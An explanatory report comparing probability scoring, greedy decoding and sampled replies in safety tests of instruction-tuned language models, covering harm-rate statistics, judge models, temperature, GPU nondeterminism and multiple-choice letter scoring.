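# Probability scoring, greedy decoding and sampled answers in safety tests of instruction-tuned language models

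## What are the ways to score a model's answer in a safety test?

A safety test of a language model consists of a set of prompts, many of them requests for something harmful, and a rule that turns the model's response to each prompt into a number. A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply, so an evaluator can score it in several ways. The evaluator can read some of those probabilities directly, without having the model write anything. The evaluator can also have the model write one reply by always choosing the most probable next word, then check whether that reply is harmful. A third option is to draw one or more replies at random and check each of them.

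The same model can look quite safe under one of these methods and rather unsafe under another, even when both measurements are correct. This happens because of what a language model computes.

### From next words to whole replies

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to one, called the next-token distribution. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives an example with the prompt "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Softmax turns logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

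To write a reply, the software picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text, computes a new distribution, picks again, and carries on until a special end token comes up. The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is therefore a product with one factor per token:

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Such products shrink quickly. If a reply has 100 tokens and each had a probability of 0.9 given the tokens before it, the whole reply has a probability of about 0.00003. Evaluators therefore usually work with log-probabilities, which turn the product into a sum and give numbers that are easier to handle, in this case −10.5. Almost any particular reply of some length is improbable, even one that is typical of the model. A model that nearly always refuses a request may still give each exact wording of the refusal only a tiny probability.

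How the software picks each token is a separate choice from the model itself. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampled generation draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, written τ, reshapes the distribution before the draw by dividing every logit u by τ:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

A temperature of τ = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the textbook's four-word example, lowering τ to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises the probability to 0.95. Raising τ to 10 flattens the four probabilities to between 0.23 and 0.27. The formula is undefined at τ = 0, but the top token's probability approaches 1 as τ approaches zero, so "temperature 0" has become another name for greedy decoding.

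Jurafsky and Martin write that practitioners generally avoid greedy decoding with large models because it produces generic, repetitive text, and that sampling is the most common method. Each odd token in the tail of the distribution is unlikely, but there are so many that plain sampling picks one often enough to produce weird sentences. Many setups therefore cut off the tail. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

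All of these settings change the probabilities of whole replies. *Saffron-1* (2025), a paper on defending models while they generate text, formally describes a decoding algorithm as defining a distribution over continuations for a given model and prompt. Greedy decoding is the extreme case, with all the probability on one continuation. A harm rate therefore depends on both the model and its decoding settings, and a rate published without those settings is hard to interpret.

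### Refusals and judges

After its first stage of training, a model continues whatever text it is given, so it may well answer a harmful question. Developers then train it on instructions paired with suitable responses, and after that on pairs of replies in which people have marked one as better. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a user asks for help embezzling money. The preferred reply is a refusal that mentions embezzlement is a felony, while the rejected reply starts with advice on fake expense reports. Training makes replies like the preferred one more probable and replies like the rejected one less probable. In this report, "instruction-tuned model" means a model that has gone through both of these later stages.

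Softmax gives every token some probability, however small, because the exponential function is never zero. A harmful reply can therefore be made less likely but not impossible, unless top-k or top-p sampling cuts off a token it needs. Strictly speaking, a test that samples answers can only measure how often a model refuses a request, not whether it refuses.

Counting refusals or harmful replies requires a person or a program to label the text. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls this difficulty the "Key Problem" of evaluation, because people can express one idea in many ways and the best automatic tools for recognising that two wordings mean the same thing are language models, the same kind of system being tested. Safety evaluators mostly accept this circularity and use a judge. *Saffron-1* describes a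 common arrangement in which a separate model decides whether a reply violates a set of safety criteria. A judge can also be a smaller classifier or a plain rule, such as a search for refusal phrases.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) studies how training a model on one narrow task can spoil its behaviour elsewhere, and uses a judge model to score replies for dangerous content. The judge receives the request and the reply, and must answer with one token, either REFUSAL or a number from 0 (actionable harmful information) to 100 (nothing that could enable harm). The researchers average the possible numbers, weighted by their probabilities in the judge's next-token distribution, instead of sampling one. They count scores below 30 as misaligned. The test therefore combines sampled replies with scores calculated from probabilities.

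Judges make mistakes that affect the harm rate, so switching judges can change a safety score even when the model stays the same. On a set of human-labelled replies, the two judges in that study agreed with the human labels at about 0.59 and 0.60 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One annotator labelled the set, which deliberately over-represents difficult cases. Those cases do not explain the modest agreement, because when the researchers reweighted the replies to match the ordinary mix, agreement was lower for every judge they had considered, though with wide margins of error. *Token Buncher* (2025), a paper on protecting models from harmful retraining, compares judge models and finds that one of them, LlamaGuard-3, labels many safe replies as harmful.

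### First-token scoring

The method that takes the least compute needs no judge. The evaluator runs the network once on the prompt and reads the probabilities of a few chosen tokens at the first position of the reply. In a multiple-choice safety question, these tokens are the answer letters, and the evaluator records the most probable one. Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024), in *Beyond Probabilities*, call this label-based prediction, to distinguish it from scoring whole answer options and from letting the model write an answer. For an open request, the tokens are words that often begin a refusal, such as "Sorry".

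There is decent reason to think that an answer's first token carries information about refusal. According to *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025), several studies have found that models with safety training refuse harmful requests mainly through their first few tokens, with phrases like "I cannot" and "I apologize". But first-token scoring gives the probability that an answer starts with a particular token. This equals the probability of a refusal only if every answer that starts with that token is a refusal and no other answer is. An answer that starts with "I" could continue as "I cannot help with that" or as "I would start by".

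Probability scoring needs access to the model's probabilities, a sensible list of tokens, and a single pass through the network. The evaluator uses judgement to choose the tokens before the test, rather than to label text afterwards.

### Fixed-response scoring

Instead of scoring a single token, the evaluator can write an entire reply in advance and compute the probability the model assigns to it. Biderman and colleagues, who develop a widely used evaluation library, describe the procedure. The software joins the prompt and the prepared reply, drops the last token because no prediction is needed after it, and runs the remaining text through the network. The network produces a next-token distribution at every position in parallel, so one pass is enough for a reply of any length. The software then looks up the log-probability of each token in the reply and adds these up to get the log-probability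 of the whole reply.

This method is similar to first-token scoring when the prepared reply is very short, and the two give the same ranking when the reply is one token long. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), a study of bias in language models, inserts each of four answer letters as the model's answer, computes the average log-probability of each text, and takes the letter with the highest value. The stated reason for this comparison is that tests based on written answers are noisy and depend heavily on the exact prompt.

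With longer replies, length becomes a nuisance. Every additional token makes the sum of log-probabilities more negative, so a short text tends to win against a long one. Suppose a ten-token refusal has a log-probability of −8 and a hundred-token harmful reply has −40. On the sums, the refusal is far more probable. Divided by the number of tokens, the values are −0.8 and −0.4, and the harmful reply comes out ahead. Biderman and colleagues list division by tokens, division by bytes, and subtraction of the log-probability that the text has without the prompt. None of these is wrong, but only the plain sum is the log-probability of the model writing that reply. An evaluator who normalises has moved to a measure of relative preference between texts, which is how many fixed-response tests use it anyway: they pair a safe reply with a harmful one and record which the model favours. (The benchmark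 by Domingues and colleagues offers this as an option, though their own results come from judged text.)

Probability scoring is attractive because it takes less computation than having the model write an answer. Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, count one pass through the network for a single prepared text, K passes for K answer options, and one pass per token when the model writes. By converting writing tasks into tasks with prepared answers, they cut evaluation time by a factor of 35 on average, and in the most extreme case from nearly two hours to under a minute. They tested base models of at most 7 billion parameters on mathematics, coding, factual questions and reading comprehension, so only the pass counts carry over to safety tests. Over the course of training, scores from picking among several options tracked the scores for written answers well,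 but the probability of the correct answer alone did not. On one set of trivia questions, that probability had a correlation of −0.58 with the written scores, meaning it tended to fall as the models got better at writing correct answers.

Log-probability scoring is used partly for historical reasons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training models from human preferences, explains that it is more common for models still in the first stage of training, which lack the question-and-answer format that written tests rely on. For models that have had later training, checking the written answer is standard. Safety tests mostly concern these models, so the remaining reasons to avoid written answers are the compute needed to generate them and the noise in the results.

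The other constraint is access to the model's probabilities. First-token and fixed-response scoring both require them, but Biderman and colleagues point out that many commercial interfaces do not expose them. This pushes external evaluators of models behind those interfaces towards judging the generated text.

### Judging one greedy reply

In greedy decoding, the software picks the most probable token at each step, with no random draw, until the reply ends. A judge then labels the reply. The evaluator needs an interface that allows temperature 0, but not access to the probabilities. Each reply requires one pass through the network per token, plus the judging.

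Each prompt scores 1 if the judge labels the model's greedy reply harmful and 0 otherwise, so the average score is the share of prompts whose greedy reply is labeled harmful. In principle, greedy decoding always produces the same text from the same model and prompt, so running the test again adds no information. The label also doesn't estimate how often a user who receives sampled replies would get a harmful one.

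The greedy reply is not always the most probable reply. Jurafsky and Martin describe each greedy choice as locally optimal, whether or not it looks best in hindsight. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.6 and leads to two equally probable endings, while token B has a probability of 0.4 and leads to only one. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a reply with a probability of 0.3, even though the reply through B has a probability of 0.4.

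This report calls a method sampling-free if it involves no random draw. The term covers two quite different practices, reading probabilities and judging greedy replies. Reading probabilities gives the evaluator a continuous number and requires no judge, but produces no text to examine. It fails when the chosen tokens or prepared texts are poor stand-ins for the behaviour of interest. Judging greedy replies gives the evaluator text, but depends on a judge just as much as sampling does. It fails when the greedy reply is unrepresentative of the model's distribution, or when the judge mislabels it. A reader who is told only that a safety score is "deterministic" therefore can't know which of these problems might affect it.

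### Judging sampled replies

If the evaluator samples one reply at random and judges it, the result is again 0 or 1, as with greedy decoding, but it is now 1 with probability q. This per-prompt harm probability is the chance that the judge labels one sampled reply to the prompt harmful. A single draw is a very poor estimate of q for one prompt. Averaging single draws over several hundred prompts gives a usable estimate of the average harm rate, the share of all replies that the judge labels harmful.

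With K draws per prompt, the evaluator can summarise in two ways. The share of harmful replies among the K estimates q, and it settles down as K grows. Alternatively, the evaluator can record whether at least one of the K replies was harmful. If the draws are independent, the probability of that is

1 − (1 − q)ᴷ

which keeps climbing with K for any q above zero. Averaged over prompts it becomes the at-least-one rate, and it means nothing without a statement of K. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a paper that argues against deterministic use of language models, gives the relevant range: for some prompts q lies between 1% and 10% while the greedy reply is safe. With ten draws, those values of q correspond to a 10% and a 65% chance of at least one harmful reply.

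Sampling needs no access to probabilities, but it does need a judge. Drawing K replies takes K times as much generation and judging as a single written reply, so evaluators choose K to fit their budget. Domingues and colleagues draw ten replies per prompt at temperature 1.0, which they call a limited budget, though larger than in many earlier studies in their area. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses 10,000 replies at temperature 1.0 to each of 313 harmful requests, or over three million judged replies per model. The study also judges one greedy reply per request. All but one of the models gave harmful greedy replies to at most five requests (under 1.6%). After 10,000 draws, the number of requests with at least one harmful reply was 6 to 60 times as high. The sampled count is higher because it includes requests that only occasionally lead to a harmful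 reply, whereas the greedy count includes only those where the model's default reply is harmful.

Evaluators may also use different methods for different tests. *Token Buncher* measures harmfulness with replies sampled at temperature 1.0, with top-p at 0.95, top-k at 50 and a limit of 2,048 tokens. It calls this the most commonly used configuration. For mathematics benchmarks, it uses greedy decoding, as the typical setting there.

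### One prompt, scored every way

In this invented example, an instruction-tuned model receives a harmful request, and at temperature 1 its reply can start with one of only three tokens. It starts with "I" with probability 0.70, and those replies are always refusals. It starts with "Sure" with probability 0.20, and half of those replies are harmful. It starts with "Here" with probability 0.10, and one in five of those replies is harmful. The judge makes no mistakes.

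The per-prompt harm probability is 0.70 × 0 + 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.12. Fixed-response scoring requires a prepared text, which in this example is a harmful reply that begins with "Sure" and continues for twenty more tokens, each with a probability of 0.8.

| Method | Needs probabilities | Needs a judge | What the number is | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token scoring | yes | no | chance that the reply opens with "I" | 0.70 |
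| Fixed-response scoring | yes | no | chance of one exact harmful text | 0.0023 |
| One greedy reply | no | yes | label of a single reply | 0 |
| One sampled reply | no | yes | one random draw | 1 with probability 0.12, otherwise 0 |
| Ten sampled replies, share harmful | no | yes | estimate of the per-prompt harm probability | 0.12 on average |
| Ten sampled replies, any harmful | no | yes | chance of at least one harmful reply in ten | 0.72 |

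Every value in the table is correct. The refusal figure of 0.70 leaves 0.30 for other openings, but more than half of those replies are harmless, so 0.30 is not the chance of harm. The fixed-response value is about one-fiftieth of the harm probability because it covers only one of the many wordings that the judge would label harmful.

The greedy label leaves out the most information. If the probability of "I" fell to 0.40 while "Sure" rose to 0.35 and "Here" to 0.25, the harm probability would nearly double, to 0.225, but the greedy reply would still be a refusal. The label could jump from 0 to 1 only once another opening became more likely than "I".

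Temperature changes only some of these results. If the evaluator applies a temperature of 0.5 only to the opening token, the probabilities of the three openings become about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The harm probability drops from 0.12 to 0.04, and the chance of at least one harmful reply among ten falls from 0.72 to 0.34. The greedy reply is still the same refusal.

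## Does avoiding sampling make safety scores more precise and reproducible?

Avoiding sampling in a safety test has four practical advantages. Random draws add noise to the score, and drawing enough replies to average it out costs money. Reading probabilities removes the need for a judge. A test with no random draw should also give the same result on every run.

There is little doubt that avoiding sampling saves compute. Whether it makes the score more precise depends on how the evaluator avoids sampling, and greedy replies are less repeatable than the definition of greedy decoding suggests.

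### Two sources of noise in a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. For a safety test this makes sense, because the evaluator wants to know how the model handles harmful requests in general, and the 300 prompts in the file are only a sample of them. Miller, who works at the AI company Anthropic, splits the score on question i into two parts:

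sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

Here xᵢ is the average score that the question would get over endless repeated answers, and εᵢ is the luck of one particular answer. If a harmful reply scores 1 and any other reply scores 0, xᵢ is the per-prompt harm probability. The average score over n questions then has a variance of

(Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n

Var(x) measures how much the questions differ from one another. E[σ²] is the variance that random draws cause within a question, averaged over all questions. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score.

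Adding questions shrinks both parts of the variance. Averaging K answers per question shrinks only the second part, to E[σ²]/K, so extra answers add little precision once E[σ²]/K is much smaller than Var(x). If the evaluator can read the probability of scoring 1 directly from the next-token distribution, εᵢ is zero and the second part disappears.

Miller considers a test whose questions are evenly spread in difficulty, so xᵢ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and Var(x) = 1/12. A question with probability x of scoring 1 has a within-question variance of x(1 − x), which averages 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 over all values of x. One sampled answer per question therefore gives a total variance of 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4. Reading the probabilities instead removes the within-question variance and leaves 1/12, a cut of two thirds. The last column of the table converts these variances into standard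 errors for a test of 300 questions.

| Scoring | Between questions | Within questions | Total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sampled answer | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 2.9 points |
| 2 sampled answers | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 2.4 points |
| 4 sampled answers | 1/12 | 1/24 | 1/8 | 2.0 points |
| 10 sampled answers | 1/12 | 1/60 | 1/10 | 1.8 points |
| Probabilities | 1/12 | 0 | 1/12 | 1.7 points |

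Sampling ten answers per question achieves 90% of the possible reduction in variance. An evaluator who can do this gains very little more precision from probabilities, whose main remaining advantage is that they take less computation. Treating ten answers to each of 300 questions as 3,000 independent observations would give a standard error of 0.9 points, half the correct figure, and Miller warns against pooling answers this way.

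The two-thirds cut is specific to evenly spread questions. Harmful requests are not evenly spread, because an instruction-tuned model refuses most of them nearly every time. For example, two hypothetical models could both have an average harm rate of 5%. The first gives a harmful reply to each prompt with probability 0.05, while the second always gives a harmful reply to 5% of the prompts and never to the rest. With one sampled reply per prompt, both scores have the same variance, 0.0475 divided by the number of prompts. Exact probabilities would remove all of the first model's variance, which comes entirely from sampling replies, but none of the second's, because whether it gives a harmful reply to a given prompt never changes between samples.

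The gain can be larger when the purpose is to compare two models. Miller recommends taking the difference between them question by question, because models tend to find the same questions hard and the shared part of the variation then cancels out. Suppose both models have evenly spread probabilities with a correlation of 0.5. Per question, the difference has a variance of 5/12 with one sampled answer from each model and 1/12 with probabilities, a fivefold reduction. (Miller's text gives 1/9 for the second figure, but the formula beside it gives 1/12.)

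No scoring method removes the variation between questions, and evaluators can easily underestimate it. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent, because a model tends to get questions about the same passage right or wrong together. A safety test that rewords or translates each harmful request many times has the same structure, so 300 prompts may give only as much information as a few dozen independent ones, however the evaluator scores them.

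### Lowering the temperature

Greedy decoding, like reading probabilities, involves no random draw, but it may not achieve the same thing. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the purpose is to study the model at that temperature. Lowering it alters the model's behaviour and can also move the noise elsewhere or bias the score.

Miller's first example is a test of true/false questions that the model answers with a single token. At temperature 1, the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0, the model always gives the more probable answer, so probabilities above one half become 1 and those below become 0. The average score is still 1/2. The variance within questions falls from 1/6 to zero, but the variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4.

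The total variance is 1/4, the same as with one sampled answer per question. The two match because a score that can only be 0 or 1 has a variance of m(1 − m), where m is its average, however the evaluator obtains it. So greedy decoding gives the evaluator no more precision about the wider pool of questions, and the evaluator can no longer reduce the noise by sampling more answers per question. It does remove the variation between reruns of the same questions, which is probably why it looks precise.

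In the second example, the probabilities at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, with an average of 2/3. Three quarters of that range lies above one half, so the average score at temperature 0 is 3/4. (The text gives the parameter of the new distribution as 1/4, but the average and variance that follow are right for 3/4.) The variance between questions rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. The score also overestimates the average at temperature 1 by 1/12, or about eight percentage points. Adding more questions would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct this error.

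Later papers have mixed up these figures. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, reports a single case in which the variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4 and the expected score moves from 2/3 to 3/4. The variance comes from Miller's first example and the averages from the second. They cannot occur together, since a score of 0 or 1 with an average of 3/4 has a variance of 3/16, but the error does not undermine the warning itself.

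Greedy decoding gives the correct harm rate for the second of the two invented models, both of which have harm rates of 5%. For the first model, if the greedy reply to every prompt is a refusal, the measured harm rate is 0% with a standard error of zero. That result would look unusually precise but would be too low by the full 5 percentage points.

Temperature 0 is defensible when the evaluator only needs a ranking, because a bias of similar size in every model leaves their order unchanged. Didenko and colleagues tested eleven of their twenty models at a second temperature and report that the models' order remained stable across temperatures, languages, topics and assigned roles, even though scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. However, they measured which of two legitimate choices a model prefers, and temperature could easily affect such preferences differently from rare harmful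 replies. A ranking also doesn't help a developer who must decide whether a particular model's harm rate is low enough.

### Where exact probabilities are available

Miller's preferred method, reading probabilities at the original temperature, works only for questions that the model answers without a chain of thought (written reasoning before the answer). The standard case is a multiple-choice question with a prompt that makes the model give its answer in the first token.

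The reason is that the probability of an answer after reasoning is a sum over every piece of reasoning the model might write:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(reasoning | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, reasoning)

One pass through the network gives the last factor for only one piece of reasoning. There are far too many possible pieces to add up, so the evaluator has to sample some of them, which reintroduces randomness. For such questions, and whenever a provider withholds the probabilities, Miller recommends drawing enough answers to make E[σ²]/K small compared with Var(x), again without changing the temperature.

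Open-ended safety tests require the same sum even when the model does no reasoning. The harm probability for a prompt is the total probability of every reply that the judge would label harmful, and no evaluator can list all those replies. First-token scoring and fixed-response scoring avoid this sum by measuring a narrower quantity, such as the probability that a reply starts with "Sorry". Miller's argument applies to that quantity, which has no sampling noise, but not to the harm probability it stands in for. The two-thirds cut therefore applies to a multiple-choice safety test, but it applies to an open-ended test only if the chosen tokens track harmful replies well.

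### Why temperature 0 still gives different replies

Providers don't promise that greedy decoding will give the same output every time. Anthropic warns in its documentation, as quoted by Didenko and colleagues, that identical inputs at temperature 0 may produce different outputs. According to *Stochastic CHAOS*, OpenAI gives a similar warning and attaches a system fingerprint to each reply so that users can track changes on OpenAI's side.

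The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long addition can depend on the order of the terms. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives the same result. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Language models usually run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps between two and three significant decimal digits, compared with about seven in the 32-bit format FP32.

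Something must also change the order from one run to the next. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, rejects the common explanation that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. When the company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), the results were identical to the last bit. But when it computed one row of a multiplication alone and then as part of a larger batch, the two results differed.

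Servers handle many users at once by processing their requests together in batches. The low-level programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide the additions according to the size of the batch. In a large batch, each processor core can complete whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum across several cores and then adds the partial results. As a result, the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding, depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

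No step in this process is random. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would return exactly the same replies, but a user can't control other people's requests. Didenko and colleagues attribute the variation to batching "rather than floating-point non-associativity", meaning the way rounding makes a result depend on the order of operations. According to Thinking Machines Lab, both contribute, because batching changes the order and rounding makes the order affect the result.

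To measure the effect on text, the company then gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The replies diverged further after that.

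With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were the same. These kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. For example, an ordinary kernel might divide a sum of 1,000 terms into four pieces of 250 because four cores happen to be free, whereas a batch-invariant kernel always cuts pieces of 256 and leaves a shorter one at the end. These kernels are slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel. An evaluator who runs an open-weight model can accept that delay, but one who tests a model through a company's interface has to take whatever kernels the company uses.

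### Hardware and numerical precision

Batch-invariant kernels address the effect of other users' requests on a server, but two laboratories may also have different GPUs or different numbers of them. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding on mathematics and coding problems under twelve configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes.

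In BF16, the accuracy of one reasoning model on a set of 30 competition problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the configurations, compared with zero in FP32. This test is prone to large swings because each problem is worth 3.3 points and reasoning models write thousands of tokens, any of which can start a divergence. For two ordinary instruction-tuned models, the standard deviation was just under 2 points on the same problems and under 1 point on a set of 500 problems. A typical safety test is closer to these last cases, with shorter replies and hundreds of prompts.

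The replies diverged far more often than the scores. On the 500 problems, over 90% of the reasoning model's BF16 replies differed somewhere between configurations, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for anyone who reports a single greedy run, although it doubles memory use and running time. Their compromise stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32.

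They also recommend sampling several times and reporting error bars. Sampled scores varied between configurations too, but averaging over more samples reduced the variation. For the reasoning model in BF16, the standard deviation on the 30 problems was 1.7 points with 16 samples per problem and 0.4 with 64. In FP32 with 64 samples it was higher, at 0.7, so some of this spread probably comes from ordinary sampling noise rather than rounding.

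### Small shifts in probability

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between repeated runs. They gave four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters ten questions from a general-knowledge test, processed each one alongside other questions, and repeated every setting 50 times in BF16. They compared probabilities only up to the point where the replies diverged, so the preceding text was always the same. Among the ten most probable tokens at each position, about 90% varied in probability by less than 0.01% across the runs, while for roughly 1% the variation reached 5%.

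These numbers understate the shifts in mid-range probabilities, because about 90% of the probabilities measured were close to zero and had little room to move. The variation was largest for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, a pattern that follows from the softmax function. With only two candidate tokens, a small change d in the gap between their logits changes the probability p by about p(1 − p) × d. If d is 0.1, a probability of 0.5 moves by about 0.025, while a probability of 0.99 moves by only about 0.001. Fu and colleagues found that the logits varied by similar amounts at every level of probability.

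Probability scores are therefore not perfectly reproducible, but unlike greedy replies, they change in proportion to the shift. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces flips in greedy replies to positions where the two top scores are close enough for a rounding difference to reverse their order. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one configuration gave the next token a 49.75% probability of being "know" and 43.91% of being "have", while another gave 46.64% and 46.65%. A score based on the probability of "know" would fall by about three percentage points, but the greedy reply switches to "have", and everything after it may change too.

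Suppose one of these two tokens began a refusal and the other a harmful reply. The greedy label for this prompt would jump from 0 to 1. The per-prompt harm probability would move by about three points, as the first-token score does, because both depend smoothly on the next-token distribution. If either score shifted independently by three points up or down on each of 300 prompts, its average would typically move by less than 0.2 points. Sampled replies would estimate the average harm probability with some noise, but a change of GPU would hardly affect that average itself.

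Fixed-response scoring also prevents a shift at one token from changing the next, because the text is set in advance, but small errors do add up over a long text. If an evaluator turns any probability into a yes-or-no answer, for example by recording only the most probable answer letter, a near-tie can flip that answer just as it can flip a greedy token. An evaluator who wants reproducible results should keep the probability itself.

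The two studies disagree about how batch size affects variation in token probabilities. Yuan and colleagues changed the hardware at each batch size and found more variation with smaller batches. Fu and colleagues kept to a single GPU, changed the accompanying questions, and found more variation with larger batches. Neither result supports a general rule about which batch size gives the least variation, so it makes sense to fix the batch size and report it.

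### How often refusals change at temperature 0

A model can write 80 different replies about Feynman that are all equally safe. A safety score changes only if the variation affects whether the model refuses, and in models with safety training, the first few tokens tend to determine that. The 1,000 Feynman replies were identical well past those tokens.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 12 billion parameters at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each (a seed is the starting number for the software's random draws). A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Under greedy decoding, where the seed should make no difference, between 4.9% and 12% of the prompts, depending on the model, received at least two different labels across the five runs. At temperature 1, the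 range was 12.6% to 23.6%.

The judge accounts for some of the changes at temperature 0. For one model, at least 9 of the 81 prompts with changing labels changed only because of noise in the judge. The figures also count any change between the three labels, such as from a refusal to a cautious partial answer, so they overstate how often a model switches between refusing and complying. They still show that a single greedy label is unreliable for a noticeable minority of prompts. Larsen found that labels for copyright requests were much less stable than those for other kinds. This fits the mechanism, because both the model and the judge are more likely to be near a tie when it is debatable whether a reply would be harmful.

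For one of the models, Larsen compares the label from a single reply with the label that repeated samples support. The two agreed 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen therefore considers one reply enough at temperature 0 but recommends at least three at other temperatures. Both percentages measure agreement within one temperature, so the greedy figure means that greedy labels mostly repeat. It doesn't measure how well they predict the model's sampled replies.

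Changes in both directions could also cancel out in the average harm rate. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) compared refusals to the same prompts under different batch conditions and detected no overall effect. The few labels that changed leaned towards unsafe replies, and the candidate cases disappeared with batch-invariant kernels, which points to batching as their cause. But the test could detect only effects of about 4.7 percentage points or more. Greedy harm rates are often lower than that, as in the tail-risk study, so batching could double such a rate without being detected. This suggests that nondeterminism at temperature 0 matters a good deal for an individual prompt's label but probably little for an average over hundreds of prompts, unless that average is very small.

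### Repeatable scores and valid scores

Evaluators can remove much of this variation. With an open-weight model, they can get exactly the same greedy replies every time by using batch-invariant kernels and keeping the hardware and software the same. If they also fix the random seed, sampled replies repeat just as exactly, because the software makes the same random draws on each run. Rounding affects both methods in the same way. Repeatability is therefore a weaker argument for greedy decoding than it first appears.

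A score can also repeat exactly without measuring the right thing. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, a study outside safety, Sarkar (2026) had eight models extract the rules and conditions from written prompts several times each, then compared each model's outputs with one another and with the correct answers. Mistral Large 3 was slightly more consistent than the much smaller Ministral 3, with an average overlap between runs of 0.80 against 0.77, but it was less accurate, finding 84% of the marked items against the smaller model's 94%. Across all eight models, the more consistent ones did tend to be more accurate, but one very poor model accounted for much of that relationship.

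A safety test has fewer checks of this kind, because there is usually no answer key for how often a model should produce a harmful reply. A model can have a greedy harm rate of 0% on every machine and still give harmful replies in 5% of sampled answers. Similarly, a first-token score can be stable to four decimal places even if the opening word it measures no longer predicts refusals. In both cases, rerunning the test would give the same number without revealing the problem.

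Tests of models behind a company's interface may be impossible to repeat. Sarkar queried eight models through a commercial service in May and June 2026, and by mid-August the provider had withdrawn four of them. Temperature 0, fixed seeds and batch-invariant kernels don't help once a model is gone. Sarkar could still check and correct much of the analysis because the project had saved 293 of the models' raw outputs. Later researchers can rescore saved replies, whether greedy or sampled, with a better judge, but if an evaluator saved only the probability of "Sorry", they can't find out what the model would have written next.

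## Does the most probable answer letter match what the model writes?

Evaluators use first-token scoring most often for multiple-choice questions. The prompt contains a question, a lettered list of options and usually the word "Answer:", and the evaluator records which letter is most probable as the next token. This procedure, called letter scoring here, ignores every other token, so it returns an answer even if the model would almost never start its reply with a letter.

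### Why instruction tuning interferes

A model that only continues text tends to write a letter after "Answer:", but an instruction-tuned model replies as it would in a conversation. The software inserts a marker after "Answer:" that starts the model's turn, and conversational replies often start with a pleasantry or a refusal. In an invented example, the first token is "Sure" with probability 0.55 and "I" with probability 0.38. The four letters share the remaining 0.07, of which "C" has 0.035. Letter scoring records C. If the evaluator also divides each letter's probability by the letters' total, C appears to have a probability of 50%, although 93% of replies would not start with a letter. Replies that start with "Sure" might go on to choose B, and those that start with "I" might decline to answer.

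A reply can also start with a letter that isn't meant as an answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", which letter scoring would count as an A.

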